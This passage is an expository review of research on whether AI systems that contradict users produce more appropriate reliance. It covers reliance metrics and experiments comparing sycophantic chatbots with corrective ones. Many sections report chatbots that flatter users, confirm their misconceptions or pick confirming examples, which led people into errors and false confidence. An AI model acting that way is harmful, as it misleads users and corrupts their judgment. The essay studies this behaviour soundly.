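# Does an AI's willingness to contradict users make people rely on it more appropriately?

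## What appropriate reliance means and how its causes are tested

People rely appropriately on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. The idea comes from research on trust in automation and now applies to chatbots, statistical tools that estimate risks, and clinical software that reads images. People over-rely when they follow wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice, and the same person can easily do both.

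An AI may affect how people rely on it by contradicting them. It contradicts a user when it says that the user's answer, belief or plan is wrong, or recommends a different one. A contradiction is warranted when the user is wrong. The opposite tendency, to agree with or flatter users regardless of the merits, is called sycophancy.

An AI that is willing to disagree with users may lead them to rely on it more appropriately than one that flatters them, because it can give them information they lacked. But people may also dislike being contradicted and discount the advice that comes with it. Or they may take contradiction as a sign of independence and believe the AI more, whether or not it is right. These possibilities are hard to tell apart without defining and measuring reliance carefully.

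### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes trust as the attitude that a system will help its users in an uncertain situation. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, for instance by asking people to rate it from 1 to 7. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the user does with the system's advice.

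Trust in an AI and reliance on it are loosely related. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants' trust in the AI correlated at .425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. But following recommendations is the wrong goal, because someone who wholly trusts a faulty system will follow its mistaken recommendations too. Participants who trusted the AI more also used the underlying evidence less, though it was their best chance of catching the AI's errors.

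People sometimes rely on AI even when they have a low opinion of it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but still relied on it heavily. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates discuss reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. These students still adopted its answer to the fifth and last puzzle 61% of the time. Some switching would have happened by chance, because the researchers had picked a last puzzle on which each student felt unsure, but 61% was significantly above their chance baseline. Yet when later asked how likely they would be to follow the chatbot's advice in a real situation, the same students gave it 2.5 out of 7.

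Behaviour can also change without a change in trust ratings. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read an AI's written reasoning, some of which contained planted errors. Confident wording cut the odds that they detected an error by roughly two-fifths but did not change their trust ratings.

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) is the study that bears most directly on contradiction. Its 46 participants judged which of two boxes held more dots and then heard from one of four virtual advisors, each a recorded voice with a photograph. The advisors were right about 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time, in every combination. Half the participants were never told which answers were correct. They gave lower trust ratings to advisors who contradicted them more often, and their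 ratings showed no effect of accuracy. But the advisors' influence on their judgments depended on both agreement and accuracy. A researcher who looked only at the trust ratings would have missed that participants were picking up some sign of who was accurate. However, the effect of accuracy on influence in these 23 people was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance.

Studies need to measure trust and reliance separately. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) recommends this after finding that familiarity with a financial scenario was associated with greater intended reliance but less strongly linked to trust. People's actual behavior is better evidence of reliance than their stated intentions.

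### The judge-advisor experiment

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users type next, but mostly don't show what they privately believe or later decide. Researchers therefore use the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and may then revise the answer.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports a typical experiment on reliance. In each of 30 rounds, participants read 22 facts about a real speed-dater and that person's date, and predicted whether the speed-dater would want to see the date again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction, with a note on whether it matched their own, and submitted a final prediction. Each participant earned an extra dollar if one prediction, drawn at random at the end, was correct.

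Researchers need a participant's first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, to tell whether the participant followed that advice or already agreed with it. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected this first answer.

When a question has two possible answers, a trial can end in eight ways, because the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer can each be right or wrong. In four of these, the user and the AI agreed from the start, so they show little about reliance. The informative four begin with a disagreement, after which the user can switch from a wrong answer to the right one, keep a wrong answer, keep a right answer, or switch from a right answer to the wrong one.

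Studies measure reliance in several ways, some better than others. The agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's, is a poor measure because a user who happens to think like the AI scores high without ever taking its advice. The switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the user adopts the AI's answer, is better but doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong. Many recent studies measure the two separately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines "relative AI reliance" as the share of correct contradicting advice that users adopt, and "relative self-reliance" as the share of incorrect contradicting advice that they resist.

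The switching gap is the rate of switching to right advice minus the rate of switching to wrong advice. It equals the sum of the two relative measures minus one. A gap of zero means users cannot tell good advice from bad. The last common measure is final accuracy, either over all trials or only those that began with a disagreement.

### One hundred disagreements

In practice, final accuracy is often the measure that matters most, but it can badly mislead us about why people did well. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right on each question.

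| AI right in | Switches when AI is right | Switches when AI is wrong | Final answers correct | Switching gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 50% | 35 + 15 = 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 80% | 80% | 56 + 6 = 62 | 0 |
| 70 | 70% | 20% | 49 + 24 = 73 | 50 points |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 24 + 14 = 38 | 0 |

In each sum, the first number counts right answers the user took from the AI, and the second counts right answers the user kept.

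Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 questions, with the AI right on 70 and the user right on the other 30. A user who switches to the AI's answer half the time, regardless of who is right, ends with 50 correct answers. If something makes the AI more credible, so that the user switches 80% of the time, correct answers rise to 62. Judged by accuracy alone, this would look like an improvement in reliance. But the user has become no better at telling right advice from wrong, and the whole gain comes from deferring more often to an AI that happened to be right more often than the user. If the AI were right on only 30 of the questions, the same deferential user would get 38 correct, while a user who never switched would get 70.

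Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and *s* the rate at which an undiscriminating user switches to the AI's answer. The share of correct final answers is *qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*), so each extra point of switching adds 2*q* − 1 points of accuracy. Credibility therefore helps when *q* is above one half and hurts when it is below. The user in the third row shows better reliance by taking most of the right advice and little of the wrong advice.

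However, that user gets 73 right, only three more than the 70 they would have got by following the AI every time.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, but its accuracy when it disagreed with the person, *q*, was only about 62%, because people and AI tend to agree on the easy cases. People adopted its contradicting advice in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, a switching gap of 14 points. On those figures, about 52% of disagreements ended in a correct answer, while always deferring to the AI would have given 62%. People had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they switched too rarely to match that accuracy.

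Berger and colleagues separate these two things with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell a signal from noise separately from how readily they report a signal. Here the signal is right advice. The model converts each switching rate to a *z*-score, its position on a standard bell curve. Discrimination (*d′*) is the *z*-score for right advice minus the *z*-score for wrong advice. Response bias (*c*) is minus the average of the two, so a negative value means a general readiness to accept advice. In the table, the users who switch 50% and 80% of the time both have a *d′* of zero, while *c* drops from 0 to −0.84. The discriminating user has a *d′* of 1.37. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which indicates weak discrimination and a strong reluctance to switch. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for this kind of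 analysis because two AI systems can yield identical accuracy while shifting how much evidence their users demand before accepting something.

### Comparing users with a rational decision-maker

A deeper complaint about the usual definition is that it judges people by outcomes they could not have known. Someone who follows an AI that is right nine times in ten is not being foolish the one time it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) add, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, that the definition can produce contradictory diagnoses. For example, the user in the second row of the table makes 38 errors, 24 by following wrong advice and 14 by rejecting right advice. Over-reliance looks like the main problem, yet the user would score higher by always following the AI.

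Guo and colleagues define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. They then judge that level by what it costs. Three scores set the scale:

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always following the human.
- The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations, and picks the better bet each time.
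- The third score belongs to a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did, but who chooses the best cases in which to do so.

The drop from the benchmark to the third score is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The drop from the third score to the user's actual score is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, the loss from relying on the AI in the wrong cases.

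If we assume for simplicity that the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the discriminating user in the table has a baseline of 70, the score from blind deference, and a benchmark of 100. This user adopted the AI's answer 55 times (49 right, 6 wrong) and scored 73. An ideal chooser who also switched 55 times would switch only to right answers and keep the 30 answers the user had right, scoring 85. The user therefore lost 15 answers by switching too seldom and 12 by switching in the wrong cases, and gained 3 of the 30 answers available above blind deference. In a real task the benchmark would be below 100, because some cases are uncertain.

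This accounting changed the interpretation of all three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations made them over-rely. People did follow the AI more often than a rational user would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the humans that even a rational user would have gained almost nothing by adding the human's opinion to the AI's, so the experiment was a poor test of how well people combine the two.

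The third, on predicting rearrest, concerns the judge-advisor format itself, in which participants answer before they see the AI's prediction. Those who did so came closer to the right overall level of reliance than those who saw the prediction at once, though their discrimination loss was slightly higher. Asking for a first answer may therefore change how people rely on the AI, which is what the format is meant to measure.

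The main analysis may overstate the losses because it treats the observed data as if they revealed the right choice in every case, which sets the benchmark as high as possible. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser, more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions.

### Four treatments in one

A study of reliance has to identify what caused it as well as measure it. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to an AI that contradicts them or to one that does not, and the first group relies more appropriately. Something about the contradicting AI made the difference, but it could be any of at least four things: how often the AI disagrees, how often it is right to disagree, its tone, and what users learn about it beforehand. To isolate the effect of one, an experiment has to vary it and hold the others constant.

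Lu and Yin varied how often a model agreed with people while keeping its accuracy the same. Over the first 20 speed-dating questions, the model gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group. Its accuracy was 70% in every group because, whenever they made it contradict a correct majority, they also made it contradict a mistaken one. Participants got no outcome feedback. On the last 10 questions every group saw identical predictions, so any difference in how often people switched to the model's answer had to come from their earlier experience. People who had seen more agreement switched more, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Frequent disagreement therefore mostly moved people from the first row of the table toward the second, where they give the model less credibility.

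The pairing is a careful control because half of the model's contradictions, measured against the majority's answers, were warranted in both groups that saw any. Holding overall accuracy steady does not guarantee this. In Pescetelli and Yeung's design, the two advisors with 80% accuracy differed both in how often they disagreed and in how often their contradictions were warranted. By the researchers' own probabilities, 75% of the more agreeable advisor's contradictions were warranted, compared with about 63% of the other's.

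To isolate the effect of how often the AI is right to disagree, an experiment has to keep the number of contradictions fixed. Jones and colleagues had their chatbot agree with each student on two of the first four puzzles and contradict the student on the other two. They varied whether it was right on all four, on two, or on none, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth puzzle the chatbot always disagreed. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier puzzles and 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four.

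That is a large effect on credibility, but the students showed no clear sign of discriminating between right and wrong answers. Across all the groups, they switched on 76% of the last puzzles when the chatbot was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference well within chance. The effect on credibility may also not come from the contradictions alone, because the chatbot's agreements became less truthful along with them.

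Testing the effect of tone requires changing the wording of a message while keeping its content the same. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used language models to rewrite replies to people's accounts of their own moral conflicts, making the replies more receptive without changing the verdict. Participants saw both versions side by side and chose, among other things, which commenter they would rather approach with a personal problem. This design isolates tone well, but it measures preference rather than reliance. The test of reworded reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?* comes closer to measuring reliance because it counted the errors people caught.

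To test the fourth ingredient, researchers keep the AI the same and change only its description. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI without a label to the same AI with a label saying that it was an AI, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and could harm relationships and well-being. Labels could change how people saw the AI and reduce their dependence on it, but they did not reduce its influence, which ratings alone would not have shown.

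The most familiar comparison, between a sycophantic chatbot and an accurate one, isolates none of the four. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more than a non-sycophantic one. But an accurate chatbot will disagree more often than a sycophantic one, will more often be right when it does, and will probably sound less warm. Any of these differences could change reliance. Their effects could also cancel out, if users learned from the corrections but resented how they were delivered, and an experimenter who saw no overall effect couldn't tell that this had happened.

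If an experiment compares only a flattering chatbot with a contradicting one, researchers can't tell whether flattery raised reliance or contradiction lowered it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, because affirmation and challenge may each have separate effects. Two of its studies also include a challenging chatbot. But experiments about personal disputes usually have no answer key, and researchers can't compute a switching gap without one.

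## The view that being contradicted improves reliance

On this view, when a question has a right answer, an AI that objects to a person's mistake gives them a chance to reconsider, whereas agreement gives them no reason to. Contradiction works by informing people, so they don't have to enjoy it or think better of the AI for it.

The less obvious part of the argument is that people can learn from an AI's agreement only if it is willing to contradict them. If it would have agreed with whatever they said, its agreement is no evidence that they are right.

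### What agreement is worth

Suppose a user is right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions. When the AI answers for itself, it is right on 80% of them, and its mistakes are independent of the user's. But with probability *s*, it repeats the user's answer instead.

If *s* is 0, the AI always gives its own answer. The user and the AI are both right on 48% of the questions (0.6 × 0.8) and both wrong on 8% (0.4 × 0.2), so they agree on 56%. When they agree, the user is right 48 times in 56, or 86% of the time. The user began with a 60% chance of being right, so agreement is good grounds for more confidence in the same answer. They disagree on the other 44% of questions, where the user is right only 12 times in 44, or 27% of the time.

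If *s* is 0.5, the AI agrees automatically on half the questions, and the user is right on 60% of those. Including these automatic agreements lowers the user's chance of being right after agreement from 86% to 69%. If *s* is 1, all agreement is automatic and that chance is back to 60%, so the user learns nothing from asking the AI. In general, the chance is (0.48 + 0.12*s*) / (0.56 + 0.44*s*).

| Chance that the AI merely repeats the user (*s*) | Questions with a disagreement | User right after agreement | User right after disagreement | Score from always taking the AI's answer |
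|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 86% | 27% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| 1 | 0% | 60% | (never happens) | 60% |

The 27% doesn't change because an AI never disagrees while it is flattering someone, so every disagreement comes from a question on which it gave its own answer. An objection from a sycophantic AI therefore deserves as much weight as one from a candid AI, even though it is rarer. This assumes that the AI flatters at random. If it gives way mainly when it is unsure, its objections deserve more weight. Sycophancy harms the user by suppressing objections the AI would otherwise have made, and the last column shows how much.

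The argument favours an AI whose answers don't depend on the user's, not one that contradicts people for its own sake. Suppose the AI never flatters, but automatically takes the opposite side from the user on half the questions. When it agrees, the user is still right 86% of the time, because it agrees only when giving its own answer. Its objections, though, are now nearly useless, because after one the user is right exactly half the time and gains nothing by switching.

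The numbers also depend on the user and the AI making unrelated mistakes. At the opposite extreme, where the AI errs only on questions that the user also gets wrong, they agree on 80% of the questions, and agreement raises the user's chance of being right to only 75%. People and language models learn from many of the same books and websites and may well share misconceptions, in which case even a perfectly candid AI will sometimes confirm them.

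A bigger problem is that a high score in this arithmetic does not establish appropriate reliance. A user who accepts every contradiction scores 80% in the first row but has a switching gap of zero. More contradiction gives users more chances to correct themselves, but they need something they can check, such as a counterexample or a reason, to tell good corrections from bad ones.

### A rational user and a chatbot that picks the examples

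Users rarely know how sycophantic their chatbot is. Someone who assumes it is fully candid will be 86% sure of an answer after it agrees, even if the answer has only a 60% chance of being right. Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out what happens to such a person over a whole conversation in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

The user in the model is rational. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence, and have no particular wish to be proved right. Their one mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world.

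The user sees a little data, picks a hypothesis with a probability that matches how likely it now looks, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and returns examples from the real process. With enough examples, the user's beliefs settle on the hypothesis that best fits that process. A sycophantic chatbot instead returns examples of the kind that would occur if the user's hypothesis were true. The user treats each one as new evidence and grows steadily more confident in the hypothesis.

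Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, these conversations make no progress. Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability of seeing an example, given what the user believed beforehand. When the user picks a hypothesis according to those beliefs and the chatbot draws examples from it, the examples appear with that same probability. The two terms cancel, so the average belief in each hypothesis stays what it was after the first piece of data.

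For example, if 100 users each think that hypothesis A has a 60% chance of being true and B has a 40% chance, about 60 of them will suggest A to the chatbot and 40 will suggest B. After a long enough conversation, the first group is almost certain of A and the second is almost certain of B, although the 100 users as a whole are still split 60 to 40.

This result is stronger than the familiar complaint that people like to hear what they already believe, because the harm can occur even when the user is unbiased. But it occurs only if the user doesn't know how the chatbot chose its examples. A user who knew would expect confirming examples whether or not the hypothesis was true, and would learn to ignore them.

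To test the model, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Players can easily settle on a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that increase by 2", and such a guess is hard to give up because every example that fits it also fits the true rule.

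Each participant went through three rounds with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every round they saw a sequence, stated their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot's instructions differed between five groups, and the share of people who ended with the right rule differed too:

| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
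|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Gave even numbers that broke the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Praised the user, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% | not given |
| Gave even numbers that fitted the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot did as badly as the one instructed to confirm. Its users found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, and they finished more confident than they started. The praise in the third row did no obvious further harm, which suggests that the choice of examples caused the problem, not the warm tone.

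The second row matters most for the view that contradiction helps, and it is only moderately encouraging. A chatbot that produced counterexamples did better than one that produced confirming examples, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = .143). The counterexample chatbot's advantage over the ordinary chatbot was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. It did about half as well as a chatbot that ignored the user's ideas.

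One possible reason is that a counterexample can be too specific to the player's current guess. If the guess is "even numbers that increase by 2", the chatbot might offer 2-8-14. That rules out the guess but not "even numbers going up in equal steps", so the player moves on to another guess that is too narrow. Random even numbers rule out many wrong guesses at once. This fits the arithmetic above, where the useful AI was the one whose answers didn't depend on the user's. More people dropped out of the random group (16.1% gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8% of the group that saw confirming examples), but counting all of them as failures would still leave a success rate of roughly 25%.

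Counterexamples had a much clearer effect on confidence. Among people who never found the rule, those who saw counterexamples became 15.8 points less confident, while those who saw confirming examples became 10.5 points more confident. This is a benefit of counterexamples, since people who are wrong should be less sure. However, confidence fell further in the counterexample group as a whole than among those in it who didn't find the rule, which implies that the people who did find it lost even more confidence, although they had the right answer.

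Batista and Griffiths point out that the puzzle is abstract and the stakes are low. It also measures what people discover rather than whether they follow advice. The chatbots never recommended a rule for players to accept or reject, and every sequence was a true example of the rule, so no player had to deal with a mistaken contradiction.

### Debugging with a chatbot that corrects mistakes

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary use. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates, all novices in machine learning, to repair two programs that train models, one to predict people's incomes and the other to predict the quality of wine. They had planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as failing to put the input variables on a common scale.

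Every student used both chatbots, one per program, and the researchers balanced the order across the group. The students looked over the code, wrote down what they thought was wrong, and then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it with the chatbot's help. A separate language model used the student's messages and the official solutions to identify what the student had misunderstood, and passed this diagnosis to the chatbot in use. One chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic. The other had no extra instructions and tended to correct misconceptions included in the diagnosis.

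The students did far better with the corrective chatbot. Bo and colleagues scored the repaired models on a scale from 0% (no better than the broken version) to 100% (as good as the fully fixed one). The average was 49.3% with the corrective chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot it was 4.8%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made the model worse.

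The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to about the same degree, but the quality of the advice they relied on differed. Over-reliance on unhelpful advice took up 47.4% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the corrective one. One student, who later said, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," asked the sycophantic chatbot about an imaginary problem, received code to solve it, and spent several more turns trying to get that code to run.

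The gap between 47.4% and 3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows partly from how the researchers defined over-reliance. They counted a stretch of work as over-reliance if the student asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception and the student acted on it. A chatbot that seldom confirms misconceptions can seldom cause over-reliance in this sense. In a judge-advisor experiment, the user and the AI would count as agreeing from the start, and researchers normally set such cases aside. The difference in the repaired models doesn't depend on this definition, so it is better evidence.

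The students also rated 12 statements about each program, before and after, from −100 (surely false) to 100 (surely true). The corrective chatbot shifted their confidence towards the truth, mostly by weakening wrong beliefs, and did not measurably harm correct ones. The sycophantic chatbot produced no significant shift. But the number of statements that students got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. As in the number puzzle, correction had a clearer effect on people's confidence than on their accuracy.

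Most of the students did not notice that the chatbots differed in sycophancy, and 17 of the 24 (71%) described no such difference in interviews. Twelve of those saw no difference at all, and the other five mentioned things like formatting or the depth of the explanations. Some students thought they had done worse with one chatbot because they had asked it poor questions. Students' ratings of helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly across chatbots either.

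The lack of a clear difference in ratings counts against the view that contradiction works mainly through people's opinion of the AI. If students had resented the corrective chatbot or admired its independence, they should have rated it differently. They seem to have simply used the better information. However, with only 24 people, a modest difference in ratings could easily have gone undetected, and at least one student did hold a correction against the chatbot. When told that the model was overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to work well on new data), this student refused to believe it, ignored the suggested fix and gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability.

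A more serious limitation is that the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in willingness to contradict. Bo and colleagues had a language model compare the chatbots' answers to 80 questions that contained a misconception. It rated the corrective chatbot more accurate on 68% of them and the sycophantic one on 23%. On open-ended questions, which contained no misconception to confirm, the two were about equally accurate. So the experiment partly compares good advice with bad advice, as do other comparisons of an accurate chatbot with a sycophantic one.

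The corrective chatbot was also briefed by a model that had seen the answers, so its contradictions were much more likely to be warranted than those of an ordinary chatbot, which has to work out the problem for itself. The experiment can't show how novices would respond to a confident but wrong correction, but someone who just follows the chatbot when lost would presumably follow that too.

The benefit may also depend on people saying what they think, because a chatbot can only agree with or correct a belief that the user has stated. In pilot sessions, some students just asked what was wrong with the code, and the sycophantic and corrective chatbots then behaved alike. Bo and colleagues therefore encouraged participants to start from their own hypotheses.

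### Software built to criticise

Engineers were building software to contradict people long before chatbots. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) reviews programs that take in a problem and the user's full or partial solution, then return a critique of that solution. An ordinary expert system takes in only the problem and returns an answer for the user to accept or reject. A critiquing system doesn't need an answer of its own, just as a spelling checker can flag a word without being able to write the sentence.

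The best-tested relevant example is the Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, which helped laboratory technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. The technologist did the analysis, and AIDA checked for wrong steps, missing steps and an incomplete procedure. It also checked whether the final answer fitted the data and was plausible to begin with. For example, the antibody anti-E very rarely occurs alone in a patient whose blood is Rh-negative, so AIDA would flag that answer.

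In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) gave four cases to two groups of technologists, one with AIDA and one with no computer help. The AIDA group misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases (*p* < 0.000005). Its members also did better than the control group on the one case that was beyond AIDA's full competence, though this was only a trend.

That last case is interesting because expert systems of the period were known for being brittle. *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies* (Guerlain, 2002) describes brittle automation as automation that works well in the situations it was designed for, but otherwise gives up or attempts something completely inappropriate. People who supervise such a system often fail to notice that it has gone wrong. Guerlain and colleagues thought AIDA's users were better placed because they were doing the task themselves,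 which gave them a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

Because the control group had no help at all, this trial shows that criticism beat nothing, and leaves open whether it beat plain advice. A further study by the same researchers, which Irandoust summarises, made that comparison. In one condition the computer criticised the technologists' work, and in the other it did the work for them. Where the computer's knowledge was adequate, the two groups made about the same number of errors. Where its knowledge was incomplete, misdiagnoses rose by 29% among users of the automated version. (Irandoust doesn't say whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points.)

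This is better evidence about reliance than the debugging study, because it includes a case the computer was not equipped to handle. It suggests that people can benefit from a machine's objections without being misled by its mistakes. Irandoust argues that users of the critic stayed vigilant because they kept responsibility for the problem.

But that vigilance may come from doing the work and have little to do with being contradicted. Only the technologists with the critic had analysed the case themselves. A third group that analysed the case and then saw the computer's answer, without being criticised, might have been just as well protected. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the rearrest experiment gives some reason to suspect this, since people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the right overall level of reliance.

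Users can also misjudge what it means when a critic doesn't object. If the critic never objects to a right answer and catches 80% of wrong ones, the user in the earlier example, who is right 60% of the time, can be 88% sure of an answer that draws no objection. If it catches only 20% of wrong answers, the user can be 65% sure. A user who doesn't know that a case lies outside the critic's competence will be far too confident in an answer the critic doesn't challenge, and the critic can't warn them about errors it doesn't recognise.

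Older research on design software bears on whether an AI should raise objections unprompted or only when asked. Irandoust cites a study in which designers could call up a software critic on demand. They often did so too late, after they had built on a poor choice and it had become hard to fix. People who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to ask for criticism. Critics that give feedback without being asked avoid this problem, but professional designers found that such critics could disrupt creative work by interrupting at the wrong moment.

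How a critic arrives at its objections matters too. Some critics compute their own solution and report where the user's differs. Irandoust warns that this can confuse people when a problem has several good solutions, and can nudge them into making their work resemble the computer's. Other critics look for specific faults that the user can check, such as a broken rule or a skipped step. AIDA largely checked for specific faults, while a chatbot that replies "I think the answer is B" is closer to a critic that computes its own solution.

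AIDA worked in a narrow field with settled procedures. Critiquing systems have had less success with medical diagnosis in general, where a fraction of the relevant facts often isn't enough. Today's language models contain vastly more knowledge than AIDA did, but they may still have very little information about the user. Irandoust describes a simulation in which human reviewers criticised general practitioners' decisions using only the patients' records. The reviewers asked for more information 90 times over 87 visits, and the doctors could supply it for 64% of those requests. Afterwards the reviewers changed 26% of their criticisms.

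## The view that people dislike and discount an AI that contradicts them

A correction helps only if the person accepts it, and on this view many people don't. They like an AI less when it contradicts them, give its advice less weight than it deserves, and eventually switch to a more agreeable one. Contradiction would then drive users away before it could improve their judgment.

Disliking an AI, discounting what it says and no longer using it are separate reactions. A person can resent a correction and still act on it, or enjoy a compliment without believing it. Most of the relevant experiments measure what people think of the AI, some measure whether their beliefs change, and very few measure whether they follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

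### How much discounting would cancel the benefit

Suppose again that a user is right on 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and that the AI is right on 80% when it answers for itself. Over 100 questions, a candid AI disagrees with the user 44 times and is right in 32 of those disagreements. If the user switches to the AI's answer in a share *w* of disagreements, with no sense of who is right, they gain 32*w* right answers and lose 12*w*, finishing with 60 + 20*w*. An AI that repeats the user's answer half the time produces half as many disagreements, and its user finishes with 60 + 10*w*.

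The candid AI therefore does more good even if people discount its objections, as long as they accept them more than half as readily as the half-flattering AI's. If people accept 50% of the half-flattering AI's rare objections, they score 65. They score higher with the candid AI if they accept more than 25% of its objections. This assumes that the AI is right in most disagreements. If it were usually wrong, people would do well to discount its objections.

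### Ratings after a disagreement

The best-known evidence that people dislike contradiction comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues posted in 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026 with an extra experiment. In all, 2,405 Americans took part in its three experiments on personal disputes.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o had supported the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's supportive reply, and others read a version that used the forum users' arguments to say the poster was wrong, written in GPT-4o's usual style. In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their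 own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

In the live conversations, people preferred the approving chatbot to the disapproving one. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. These differences are consistent but not large. The 13% difference is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

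Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, so it is hard to say how much of this reflects a dislike of contradiction. In hidden instructions, they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The disapproving chatbot had the same instructions whatever the user had done, so its contradictions may often have been unwarranted. It resembles the AI in the earlier arithmetic that automatically takes the opposite side, and people have good reason to rate such an adviser lower. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

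In an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model on its default settings. Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. But those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts more fully.

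People's feeling that they learned something is weak evidence that they did. The longer replies are better evidence because they are behaviour, and they suggest that people were not ignoring the challenging chatbot. The default model's effects were close to the validating chatbot's in every respect, so an experiment that compares a contradicting AI with an ordinary chatbot has a baseline that is already rather agreeable.

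The same pattern appears with a newer model. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini in four versions: three with instructions to make it "objective", mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and one with no such instructions. The instructions told the objective version to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason.

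The researchers first measured accuracy under pressure, using a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer to factual questions. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on general-knowledge questions without any pressure, so the instructions had changed the model's resistance to pressure rather than its knowledge.

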